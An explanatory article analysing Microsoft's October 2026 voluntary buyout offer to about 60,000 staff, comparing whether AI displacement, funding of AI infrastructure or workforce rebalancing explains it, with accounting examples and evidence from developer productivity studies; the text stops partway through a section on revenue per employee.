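# Microsoft's October 2026 buyout offer: are workers being replaced by AI, or is payroll paying for AI infrastructure?

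## What Microsoft offered in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, Microsoft offered severance pay to about 60,000 of its employees if they chose to leave. The company calls the program the Voluntary Exit Offer, and most of the press calls it a buyout. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, announced it in a memo to staff that the company also published on its blog. Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers and chips for AI at the time, and people soon disagreed about what AI had to do with the offer.

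The 60,000 figure is the number of employees who may accept the offer, not the number who will leave. Coleman gave no headcount in her memo. The figure came from news reports, and Microsoft then confirmed it to several outlets, including the trade magazine CRN (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). Many news stories give the share as 27%, which is 60,000 divided by the 223,000 employees Microsoft had on 30 June 2026.

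In early December 2026, nobody outside Microsoft knew what share of eligible people were accepting the offer. On 4 December, *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026) reported only the company's forecast of under 5%, which means fewer than 3,000 people, or about 1.3% of all staff. Millward's much higher figure of 18,000 leavers, or 8% of the workforce, assumes that people would accept at the same rate as in an earlier Microsoft program in the spring. That program paid more and went to older, long-serving staff, so 18,000 is better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

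### Who could accept

The offer covers Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Coleman's memo, quoted in IANS's *Microsoft offers voluntary exits to staff in India, US* (2026), opens it to "eligible employees in participating teams" at "level 70 and below". Microsoft's job levels start at 59 for entry-level staff, according to John (2026), in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff*, reported that level 70 includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, citing answers that Microsoft gave to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Eligibility does not depend on age, length of service or performance.

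Eligibility depended partly on which team someone worked in. The head of each organization decided whether its staff would get the offer, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026). Xbox, finance and others took part, while sales, some engineering groups and some corporate functions such as marketing did not. The 60,000 figure counts staff in the participating groups who were within the level limit and worked in the four countries. There is no public sign that Microsoft assessed those jobs individually and judged each one dispensable.

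Microsoft has not said how many employees in each country are eligible. It has about 23,000 employees in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Microsoft offers voluntary exit package to 60K employees* (2026), and about 6,000 in the UK.

### What the offer pays and when it closes

Microsoft describes the package as equivalent to the standard severance it gives people it lays off. Stan lists base pay that depends on tenure and level, healthcare for a fixed period, help with finding the next job, and continued stock vesting. Technology companies pay part of a salary in shares that vest in instalments over several years. Employees who resign normally lose any shares that haven't vested, but those who take the offer will continue to receive some of them after they leave. Severance differs from country to country. The day after the announcement, Kanchwala noted in *What Are The Details Of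 The Voluntary Exit Package* that Microsoft had published no figures for any of the four components.

The detailed US terms come from Avier Advisors, a financial planning firm, not Microsoft. According to the firm, as reported in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026), US employees who take the offer get two weeks of base pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 39. Five years of service would bring 20 weeks' pay, and ten years would reach the maximum. The firm also says that their stock will continue to vest for 12 months, they will get four months of career coaching, and Microsoft will not rehire them for two years.

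The formula may not apply to everyone. When Microsoft laid people off in July 2026, it paid two weeks' pay per half-year of service only at levels 65 to 67, and one week's at level 64 and below, according to the human resources publication People Matters. If the October package matches standard severance, a level 63 engineer with five years at the company would get ten weeks' pay, not 20.

Accounts of the deadline conflict. Coleman's memo called the program "time-limited" but gave no date. GeekWire reported at the time that staff had until the first week of December. According to Avier Advisors, again via Ingham, employees had until 11:59 pm Pacific time on 9 December to sign the separation agreement, and seven more days to back out. The deadline in India was 1 December, according to both The New Indian Express and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer For 60,000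 Eligible Employees Globally* (2026), so some of the conflict probably reflects different deadlines in different countries.

US law gives some support to a 9 December deadline for US staff. According to federal guidance cited in Human Resources Director's *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 staff as AI costs mount* (2026), when an employer offers a group of people extra money to resign and waive legal claims, those aged 40 and over must have 45 days to consider the waiver and seven days to revoke it. If 26 October counts as the first day, the forty-fifth is 9 December. Both dates may also be right, if employees had to state a choice in the first week of December and sign the papers a few days later. Those who accept are due to leave on 31 December 2026.

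### The cuts that came before

In 2025 Microsoft relied on ordinary layoffs, in which the company chooses who leaves. Millward counts 6,000 job cuts in May and 9,000 in July, about 15,000 together.

On 23 April 2026, Microsoft announced a Voluntary Retirement Program for long-serving US employees. A person familiar with the planning told Bloomberg that the company had never done buyouts on that scale (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers*, 2026). To qualify, an employee's age and years of service had to add up to at least 70, so a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company would just qualify (Human Resources Director, *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*). The program was open to employees up to level 67, which is senior director, except those on sales incentive plans. About 7% of Microsoft's 125,000 US employees, or roughly 8,750 people, met the conditions.

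The terms were good. GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package* describes an internal summary with these main points:

- a lump sum of eight to 39 weeks' base pay, depending on level and tenure
- up to five years of access to Microsoft's health insurance, free for the first year and at the leaver's own expense after that
- six months of continued stock vesting, or 12 months for people with at least 24 years of service, and longer still for some
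- 30 days to decide

The cash range matches the one Avier Advisors gives for October. The large difference is health insurance, which Americans usually get through their jobs and which is expensive to buy alone before Medicare, the public program, begins at 65. Avier Advisors' guide to the spring program, *Microsoft's voluntary retirement program*, points out that a standard Microsoft layoff package for levels 65 to 67 subsidizes health cover for only six months and has no five-year extension. The October offer follows the standard package, so it lacks what was probably the spring program's main attraction for someone of 58 or 60.

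Coleman told staff on 6 July 2026, in *The latest in our company transformation*, that more than 30% of those eligible had taken the retirement offer. Thirty percent of the 8,750 eligible is a little over 2,600 people, and Millward puts the total at around 3,000. Microsoft had told investors to expect a $900 million charge against a single quarter's profit for the program, but later reported that the expense was lower than expected. In the spring the company had called the program a one-time offer, but in July Coleman wrote that Microsoft would "continue exploring similar approaches". Less than four months later, it made the second offer to a group almost seven times as large.

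Coleman's July memo was mainly about layoffs. Microsoft eliminated around 4,800 roles that day, about 2.1% of its workforce, most of them in its commercial organization and the Xbox games business. Coleman warned that other parts of the company would need to make similar changes. Millward cites GeekWire as reporting that the spring retirements reduced the number of July layoffs. But Kanchwala reports that Microsoft does not regard the October offer as a substitute for layoffs and has not ruled out more.

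| Date | What Microsoft did | People affected | Who decided who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Layoffs | About 6,000 | Microsoft |
| July 2025 | Layoffs | About 9,000 | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Voluntary Retirement Program | About 8,750 eligible, over 30% accepted | Employees |
| 6 July 2026 | Layoffs | About 4,800 | Microsoft |
| 26 October 2026 | Voluntary Exit Offer | About 60,000 eligible, uptake unknown | Employees |

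Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000, to 223,000, in the year to June 2026. It cut 9,000 jobs in July 2025 alone, so it must have kept hiring.

### How a server and a salary enter the accounts

Part of the dispute over the October offer is about whether Microsoft is paying for data centers out of its payroll. Readers need five accounting terms to follow this part of the dispute, and the example of a very small company can show how they work.

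Suppose a firm takes in $200,000 a year and spends $100,000 on staff, with no other costs. Staff pay is an operating expense, meaning a running cost of research, sales or administration, so the firm deducts the whole $100,000 from that year's revenue. This leaves an operating profit of $100,000. The firm's operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, is 50%.

Now the firm buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years. Money spent on a long-lasting asset like this is capital expenditure, or capex. The firm pays the full amount at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the server's useful life, at $10,000 a year. That yearly share is depreciation. Free cash flow is the cash the business brings in from its operations, minus capital expenditure. Depreciation does not reduce free cash flow, because recording it involves no cash payment.

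Leave out tax, and assume for the moment that the server brings in no new customers:

| | Before the server | Year of purchase | Each of the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Operating expenses (staff) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Depreciation | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Operating profit | $100,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Operating margin | 50% | 45% | 45% |
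| Capital expenditure | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Free cash flow | $100,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The purchase sharply reduces free cash flow in the year it is made and doesn't affect it after that. It reduces the margin by less, but for six years. If the firm cannot sell more, it has to cut staff costs by $10,000 a year to restore its 50% margin. In the year of purchase, that cut would offset only a sixth of the drop in free cash flow.

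A firm that buys one such server every year records $60,000 of depreciation in the sixth year, six times as much as in the first, even though its yearly spending hasn't changed. A company in the middle of a building boom therefore knows that much of the cost has yet to reduce its profits.

The firm could restore its margin without cutting staff. Firms buy servers to earn money with them, and if this one brought in an extra $20,000 a year, revenue would be $220,000, costs would be $110,000 and the margin would return to 50%. Severance also delays the saving from a job cut, because an employee who leaves with 39 weeks' pay saves the employer almost nothing in base salary for the first nine months.

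### Three readings of the offer

On the displacement reading, staff are leaving because AI now does work they used to do. On the funding reading, Microsoft is cutting staff costs to free up money for AI infrastructure, whether or not AI can do the work. On the rebalancing reading, Microsoft is moving staff between businesses as its priorities change, without aiming to shrink.

All three readings appeared within days. Part of the headline on Collins (2026), *Microsoft offers 60,000 workers voluntary redundancy buyout option*, was "AI revolution could mean a quarter of its workforce can now leave", which suggests displacement and blurs the difference between being allowed to leave and being unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *60,000 Microsoft employees offered voluntary buyouts as AI buildout costs bite* gives the funding reading in its title. Microsoft's own explanation is rebalancing, and a spokesperson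 told the Seattle radio station KUOW, whose report OPB carried, that AI is not driving the buyout programs.

The three readings describe causes, and all three can apply to the same departure. Suppose an accountant in Microsoft's finance department accepts the offer. Her manager might decide not to replace her because AI software now prepares most of the monthly reports. The savings on her salary might then help hold the operating margin steady while depreciation climbs, and in the same month Microsoft might hire an engineer in a growing part of the business.

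The three explanations imply different things about what would have happened in other circumstances. If displacement by AI is the main cause, Microsoft would have had little reason to make the offer if AI tools had turned out to be poor at office work. If the main cause is the need to fund data centers, it would have made the offer even then, as long as data center costs kept rising. If the company is mostly rebalancing, it could have made a similar offer in any year when some of its businesses were growing and others were not, with or without AI.

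## Microsoft's account: moving staff, not replacing or shrinking them

Microsoft says its businesses need different people in different places as priorities change, and that staff who would rather not adapt can now leave with some money. It expects few to do so. The company explained this in two memos, statements to reporters and two interviews with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, but the explanations don't match exactly.

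### The reasons in the October memo

Coleman gave two reasons for the offer in her memo of 26 October, "Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer". People who "may be considering a future outside the company" could now leave with support. The participating organizations would get "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs", according to the text in Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees*. Millward reported that she also called the offer new for Microsoft and something the company would learn from. She said Microsoft would keep helping people build skills and find other jobs inside the company.

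Malinga (2026), in *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option*, took the second reason to mean that business units could adjust staffing without relying only on compulsory redundancies. That seems a fair reading, since a manager who has to reduce a team of 200 by six can now ask for volunteers before choosing whom to lay off.

Millward pointed out the same day that Coleman did not mention AI. This is true of the memo on Microsoft's blog, but Windows Central reported that Microsoft had edited it slightly after sending it to staff. Leaving AI out of the memo also does not amount to denying that it played a part.

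### What the July denial covered

In her July memo about layoffs, Coleman wrote that the roles cut that day "are not being replaced by AI". Two sentences later she added, "Some of the tasks we do every day can now be automated."

Both statements can be true. Suppose five people prepare customer contracts and software takes over a fifth of each person's work. The company could cut one of the five jobs and divide the remaining work among the other four. Software would not have taken over anyone's whole job, so an executive could truthfully say that AI did not replace the role. But without AI, the company would still have needed five people. Coleman's sentence clearly rules out replacing a person directly with a machine, but it may not rule out a job cut like this one.

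Her own explanation for the July cuts was that customers' needs and the business models that serve them were changing. In the commercial business, Microsoft was placing engineers alongside customers to help them adopt its technology faster. This is a clear example of rebalancing, since money moves from one kind of job to another. Xbox is a weaker example because Microsoft was handing four of its game studios to new management, which makes the games business smaller.

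Microsoft's July denial was about that month's cuts, though some coverage of the October offer repeats it. The two programs covered different groups. July's cuts fell mostly on the commercial and Xbox organizations, and the October offer excludes the commercial business, according to Reuters reporting that John cites. The closest Microsoft has come to a denial about the October offer is the spokesperson's statement to KUOW that AI is not driving the buyout programs.

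Nadella's remarks in November are hard to reconcile with that statement. At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, on 18 November, he said the offer was mostly meant to make sure that everyone "felt like they had agency in making choices". But he said this while describing how AI is reorganizing work at Microsoft, and KIRO 7's *Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026) reported that he tied the offer to the company's transformation around AI. In an interview published two days earlier by the software engineering podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, he said that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about transforming, and that if you felt stuck in such a team, you could "vote with your feet". Arshad's *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (2026) reported him saying that Microsoft wanted its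 roughly 200,000 people to flourish and even grow in number, but that they would have to be "configured in different ways".

AI is part of Nadella's explanation, but he did not say that AI now does the work of the people who leave. An engineer who resigns because she doesn't want to spend her days directing AI agents has not lost her job to one, and Microsoft may well hire someone else to direct them. Nadella also seems to have had in mind people who leave because their team is changing too slowly. In both cases, Microsoft would have had less reason to make the offer if AI had not changed how its teams work. His account therefore fits the rebalancing reading, with AI as the main reason Microsoft has to rebalance.

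### Redeployment and headcount

Microsoft has some evidence that it moves staff as well as cutting them. Coleman wrote that the company placed more than 4,000 employees in new roles in the year to July 2026, including 500 in July. The total is a little under 2% of the workforce. She did not say which jobs they left or took. In July, Microsoft eliminated nearly ten roles for every person it moved.

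Because a buyout does not move anyone to a new job, the offer fits the rebalancing reading only if Microsoft uses at least some of the freed salaries to hire people elsewhere in the company. The best evidence that it might comes from Joseph Phillips, an economist and former business school dean at Seattle University. Phillips told John that Microsoft's workforce grew 58%, from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024. The company has since announced layoffs of about 20,000, yet it still had 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026. Phillips concluded that Microsoft had been hiring while it was laying people off.

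The headcounts support his claim, with one adjustment. His figure of 20,000 appears to include the roles Microsoft cut in July 2026, after the June count. Between the 2024 and 2026 counts, the company laid off about 15,000 people but shrank by only 5,000, so it must have added about 10,000 people, plus enough to replace everyone who resigned or retired.

This is good evidence that past layoffs did not make Microsoft much smaller. It also counts against the idea that the company is mainly cutting people it overhired during the pandemic, because its headcount has fallen by only 5,000 after growing by 84,000. Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft is making room for machines*, also rejects the pandemic explanation.

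Headcount is weaker evidence about AI. If Microsoft had automated 10,000 support jobs and hired 10,000 people to run data centers, the total would not have changed. The total also doesn't reflect hiring that never happened. Microsoft added almost 17,000 people a year between 2019 and 2024, and at that pace it would have had over 30,000 more employees in 2026 than it did. Azhar notes that its revenue and headcount grew together for most of two decades but stopped doing so after 2022. AI could be one reason for the change, and another could be a decision to spend the money on something other than staff.

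### Why make the offer to 60,000 people?

Microsoft expected low uptake from the start. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*, on the morning of the announcement, that the company expected a much smaller share to accept than in the spring. A spokesperson then told John that similar programs across the industry have around 3% to 5% uptake, and that Microsoft expected under 5%. In a 28 October note to staff, made public through Business Insider, chief financial officer Amy Hood wrote that "very few people" would take the offer "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft".

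Microsoft expects fewer than 3,000 people to take the buyout. It made the offer to 60,000 partly because most people turn such offers down. A company that wants 2,400 volunteers and expects 4% of people to accept has to ask 60,000. It could ask fewer if it paid more, as Microsoft did in the spring.

Microsoft also can't easily tell which employees are somewhat inclined to leave. The spokesperson said the company wants "engaged talent", and a broad offer lets people who are not engaged identify themselves. It also spares managers from choosing who leaves, so former employees have fewer decisions to challenge in court.

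The drawback is that Microsoft can't control who volunteers. An employment lawyer told Fortune (2026) in April that buyouts appeal to people who already want a change, poor performers who fear dismissal, and people who think they can get another good job. That last group probably includes some of the staff Microsoft would most like to keep. The spokesperson said "We want the right talent in the right places", but the company chose only the teams. Eligible staff in those teams decide whether to go, so a strong engineer with an offer from a competitor can leave with severance.

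Some of those who accept would have resigned in 2027 anyway. The offer changes only when they leave, so the lasting effect on headcount will be smaller than the number who sign. Coleman's memo is addressed to people already considering a future elsewhere who could make the move "now".

Microsoft's explanation also leaves out cost. Bramwell (2026), in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake*, wrote that the company was trying to control its labor costs while avoiding layoffs. The lawyer who spoke to Fortune suggested that employers use buyouts when their people are doing necessary jobs, "maybe at prices that are too high". Both views could be true even if AI could not do the work. A wide offer with low uptake would suit a company that wants either to trim its payroll a little or to rebalance it, so the breadth of the offer does not show which Microsoft is doing.

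### 3,000 leavers or 18,000?

The company's forecast and the illustration based on the spring program differ by a factor of six:

| Assumed uptake | People leaving | Share of all staff | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,800 | 0.8% | Low end of the industry range Microsoft cites |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1.3% | Ceiling of Microsoft's forecast |
| 30% | 18,000 | 8% | Uptake of the spring retirement program |

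If 5% accept, the offer will remove fewer people than the July layoffs did. It would take an uptake of 8% to match them.

The figure is likely to be much closer to 3,000 than to 18,000. The October package lacks the spring program's long health cover. Many of those eligible in the spring could retire, but most of the October group are probably too young for that and would need another job. According to Millward, Intel, Oracle and Cisco were also cutting staff at the time.

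Many of the people most likely to accept have also already left through the spring program. About 6,000 of the 8,750 eligible employees stayed. Some of them can accept the October offer, but they turned down a better one only months ago.

Under these terms, even a worried employee has little reason to volunteer. Unless Microsoft makes its standard severance less generous, someone who declines and is then laid off could expect roughly the same payout, plus salary for the extra months worked. The offer is worth most to people who were going to resign without severance, and these teams are unlikely to have 18,000 of them in a single autumn.

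None of this shows that Microsoft's forecast of 3% to 5% uptake is right. The company did not name the programs behind that range, and its only earlier buyout on a comparable scale had an uptake at least six times the top of it. Fear of layoffs could also raise uptake, because some people prefer a known departure date to months of worry. Microsoft also has a reason to publish a low forecast, since it reassures the staff the company wants to keep.

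Hood's guidance to investors gives the forecast a little support. She gave them a separate cost for the spring program. For the October offer, she included an estimate in her cost guidance for the last quarter of 2026 but gave no separate amount, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026). A small sum would be easy to fold into the total, but if 18,000 people accepted, the cost would probably be too large to leave unexplained. Still, Microsoft has misjudged a buyout before, since the spring program cost less than Hood had forecast.

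### Whether layoffs could follow

Microsoft has not ruled out further layoffs. In July, Coleman warned that other parts of the business would need to make "similar changes" and wrote that the company was "still early on this journey". The October offer may be one of those changes, or it may come before them.

The only precedent for the offer is the spring retirement program, which Microsoft announced less than 11 weeks before the July layoffs. Windows Central took this as a sign that layoffs could follow again, adding that large companies commonly offer voluntary exits first. Azhar also thinks the offer may be a prelude to layoffs.

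However, one such sequence is weak evidence. Microsoft also laid people off in July 2025, without a similar offer beforehand. In both years the cuts came in the first month of its fiscal year, so another round in July 2027 would not be surprising, regardless of the offer. If GeekWire is right that the spring retirements reduced July's layoffs, higher uptake of the current offer could mean fewer layoffs later.

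Phillips told Arshad that he does not see the offer as a sign of major downsizing to come. Nadella has been less reassuring. Gergely Orosz, the former Microsoft engineer who hosts The Pragmatic Engineer, asked him directly whether the voluntary exits were a prelude to layoffs. Nadella did not answer the question, according to *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026). He talked about giving staff more agency and said many of the places they could move to were inside Microsoft, but that he could not promise "it'll all be the same".

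## The case that AI is displacing Microsoft's workers

Nadella would not promise that jobs at Microsoft will stay the same. Some people think this is because AI already does part of employees' work, so Microsoft can let them go. The company denies that AI is driving the buyouts. But it also publishes accounts of small teams whose AI agents write most of their code, which very likely affects how many people it needs.

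### Who makes the argument

Some coverage of the October offer hints at displacement without arguing for it. Collins had "AI revolution" in the headline, and Herrera (2026) used a similar phrase in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*. But Herrera writes that Microsoft has been cutting headcount to trim costs while it invests billions in data centers. He doesn't claim that AI does the departing employees' work, so the "shift" in his headline seems to be mainly a shift in spending.

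The more explicit arguments came earlier and concern other cuts. Malik (2025), a San Francisco writer and investor, responded to the July 2025 layoffs by comparing Microsoft to a profitable healthcare company that announces it will lay off nurses and replace them with machines. He wrote that, at least in theory, AI "will make companies more profitable while employing fewer people", and argued that executives speak vaguely because they can't say so openly.

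If Malik is right about executives, Microsoft's denials are weaker evidence, because the company would deny displacement whether or not it was happening. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that AI took over anyone's work.

Two articles about the spring retirement program contain weaker versions of the argument. In *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026), employment lawyer Domenique Camacho Moran told Fortune that buyouts were becoming popular because businesses had decided they needed fewer employees, citing AI and financial pressures. She was talking about employers in general, and her two reasons correspond to the displacement and funding readings. *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement* (Small, 2026) connected the program to Microsoft's claim that smaller teams can get more done with AI tools.

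### How faster work can lead to fewer jobs

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and checking other people's work. An AI tool halves her coding time, which saves her 20% of the week. She now does in four days what used to take five, so in a full week she can do 25% more.

Whether one of her colleagues loses a job depends on how much work the company wants done. Suppose it has 100 engineers who each finish one feature a month, and the tool raises that to 1.25. The company then needs only 80 engineers, 20% fewer, to produce the same 100 features, but it still needs all 100 engineers if it wants 125 features a month.

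The general rule is that the new headcount equals the old one multiplied by (1 + growth in output) and divided by (1 + growth in output per worker). For a 25% rise in output per engineer, it gives these results:

| Growth in total output | Engineers needed, starting from 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20% fewer |
| 10% | 88 | 12% fewer |
| 25% | 100 | None |
| 40% | 112 | 12% more |

Headcount falls only if output grows more slowly than productivity, so job losses depend largely on whether people want more of something when it becomes cheaper to make. If each feature takes 20% less labor and the company cuts its price by 20%, customers have to buy 25% more for their total spending to stay the same. That seems quite likely for some software, since firms usually have a long list of things they would build if building were cheaper. But a finance department closes the books once a month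 and has no reason to close them more often when the work gets easier. The same productivity gain therefore threatens an accountant's job more than an engineer's.

By the same arithmetic, a small productivity gain from AI could account for the October offer. Microsoft expects under 5% of the 60,000 eligible employees to leave. If 5% left, the remaining 95% could maintain their teams' output by becoming 5.3% more productive, which many people would consider a modest gain from the AI tools of 2026.

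A large productivity gain would be harder to reconcile with the offer. If AI had made these teams 25% more productive and their output had not grown, Microsoft would have 12,000 more people than it needed. It expects fewer than 3,000 to accept the buyout, which would remove less than a quarter of that surplus. Either the average gain is much smaller than 25%, or the teams are producing more, or Microsoft plans to shrink them mainly in other ways, such as not replacing people who resign.

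### How much of Microsoft's code AI writes

The best-known figure for AI-written code at Microsoft is out of date. In April 2025 Nadella told a Meta conference that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories, for some projects, was probably written by software, according to The Express Tribune's *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code*. TechRadar's *A shockingly high amount of Microsoft code is now written by AI* reported that he also said the share was rising and that AI was better at writing new code than modifying old code. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a figure of 35% for new products.

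More than a year later, the Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* still dated Nadella's 30% figure to "earlier this year". The article reported that Microsoft was canceling most of the licenses its Windows and Office division held for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Engineers there had to switch to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's own coding assistant, by the end of June 2026. The company was changing which AI tools its engineers used and had no plan to stop using such tools.

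The share of code that AI writes also overstates the labor it saves. If AI writes 30% of the code and an engineer spends 40% of her time coding, it saves her at most about 12% of her time. It saves less if she has to read and correct its code, and even less if it mostly writes the easy parts.

### Small teams with many agents

At some Microsoft teams, AI writes far more than 30% of the code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes how a small team built an AI agent that carries out multi-step office tasks. The team started with an empty repository in January 2026 and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later. Agents wrote most of the code. The team then rewrote the software that runs the product in another programming language while customers were using it.

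On 21 October 2026, nine of the engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they join the shared version. That is about 135 per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, which is too fast for anyone to review them all properly. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones and those on which the reviewers disagreed. The engineers also wrote the specifications and set the limits on what agents could do.

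The number of pull requests is a poor measure of the team's output. An agent can split one change into ten small pull requests, and a team choosing a day to write about will probably choose a busy one. Brekelmans, an engineer at Microsoft, writes that the team's practices are not a recipe for matching its count. Microsoft also sells Cowork and the tools for building such products, so it has a commercial reason to publish stories like this.

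The release date is better evidence, because a team of 11 developers, according to Arshad, got a substantial product to customers within five months. Nadella said of the team, "They build a software factory that builds the product," and has presented it as a model for the rest of the company.

Suppose a comparable product used to need 50 developers and now needs 11. Microsoft could cut 39 jobs, or it could keep all 50 people and build four products. Nadella expects an outcome closer to the second. He told the DealBook audience that people first doubted AI could write software, then asked why anyone needed software engineers, and were now rediscovering that software engineering is "very much alive". Cowork was a new product, so no existing team lost its work to the agents. At most, Microsoft avoided hiring people it would once have needed.

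GitHub, the code-hosting company Microsoft owns, has published a similar account. *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026) describes a project that used agents to add 28,858 lines of code across 345 files in under three days. It also says agents are very good at well-defined problems but need a lot of guidance on the complex ones a company would give its senior engineers.

AI can save an enormous amount of labor on a project without eliminating any jobs. Suppose rewriting a large program used to take eight people 18 months, or 12 years of labor, and one engineer with AI agents can now do it in four months. Companies rarely devote that much skilled labor to rewriting software that already works, so without AI this company might never have started the project. In that case, the agents would let the company do more without replacing anyone.

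### Savings in customer support

Customer support is a stronger example, because demand there is less likely to grow. Few customers will contact Microsoft more often just because calls cost less to answer. If AI handles a third of the calls, the company probably needs fewer people to answer them.

In July 2025, a week after Microsoft announced 9,000 layoffs, Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, the company's chief commercial officer, had told staff that AI had saved more than $500 million in call centers alone over the previous year. If a support agent costs $50,000 a year, which is only a guess, that would pay for 10,000 agents for a year.

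This comes closest to showing displacement of all the evidence from inside Microsoft, but it has gaps. Althoff gave the figure in an internal presentation, so outsiders can't check how the company calculated it. Large companies often contract out their call centers, and Microsoft's headcount would not include contractors who lost work. The saving also came more than a year before the October offer, and success at answering routine questions is weak evidence that AI can do the work of a game designer or a lawyer.

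### What happened when researchers compared developers with and without AI

Most of these accounts have no comparison group. An engineer who finishes a project quickly with AI has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by randomly choosing who gets to use AI, and several groups have done so with software developers.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analyzed three experiments involving 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large company. The first began in 2022. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. The researchers compared how many pull requests developers completed each week and found that using Copilot raised the number of completed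 tasks by about 26%.

That is almost exactly the gain in the example of the 100 engineers, but the estimate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 46%. Less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

After this experiment, Microsoft's workforce grew to about 228,000 in 2024. The 26% gain for developers who used the tool evidently did not stop the company from adding employees, at least while its business was growing fast and many employees did other kinds of work.

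METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got a very different result in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools date from early 2025. But it still matters that skilled developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, because the accounts from the Cowork team and GitHub also come from engineers describing their own work.

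In February 2026, METR reported results from a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time when they could use AI, which corresponds to 22% more output in the same time. Newly recruited developers needed about 4% less time. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers declined to join a study in which they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, and the trial could not measure its effect on them.

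The agents that Microsoft's teams used in October 2026 are much more capable than the tools in any of these experiments, and they almost certainly save more time on coding. How much time they save on a whole job is less clear, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Nadella told The Pragmatic Engineer that as code gets cheaper to generate, verifying it becomes the expensive part, according to the Chinese version of the interview, *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (AGI 2050, 2026).

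The engineer who spends 40% of her week coding could do 67% more work if AI reduced her coding time to zero and changed nothing else. No further improvement in AI coding would raise that figure. If she also had to spend an extra tenth of her week checking the AI's code, the gain would fall to 43%. The Cowork team has tried to get around this limit by having AI do much of the checking as well.

### The new work that AI creates

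Nadella's interview also contains some evidence that AI is increasing the amount of engineering Microsoft needs, even as it helps with the work. AI tools now find so many security flaws that the Windows team is under heavy pressure to fix them, AGI 2050 reports. So many coding agents now use GitHub that its engineers have to make major changes to how it stores and transfers code.

Pay for some jobs supports the same conclusion. Nadella said that salaries at Microsoft were rising very fast for systems and infrastructure engineers, and for researchers who train AI models. Companies don't usually keep raising pay for people they expect to need less. Nadella also said that engineers who work directly with customers had one of the fastest-growing technical jobs, at Microsoft and elsewhere. None of this is strong evidence about staff in finance or human resources, or about engineers with less sought-after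 skills.

Nadella acknowledged that companies were hiring fewer junior programmers but called this a temporary effect of how teams are reorganizing. He may be right, but the chief executive of a company that sells AI tools would be likely to say so either way. If AI is displacing junior programmers, much of the effect would be jobs that companies never advertised. A buyout offer wouldn't reveal this, because the people affected never worked at Microsoft.

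In October 2025 Nadella said Microsoft would start adding staff again, with far more "leverage" from AI than before, according to Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella’s Microsoft Hiring Plans Focus on AI*. His prediction has not come true so far. By June 2026 the company had 5,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, though this is an imperfect test because that year includes the 9,000 layoffs of July 2025, which came before he spoke.

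### Revenue per employee

Microsoft's revenue has been growing while its workforce has not, which can look like proof that AI is doing the work of the missing staff. Millward cites the investment bank KeyBanc, which put revenue per employee at $1.5 million in the past fiscal year, up 36% from $1.1 million the year before. He took this to show that Microsoft can do more with the same number of people or fewer.

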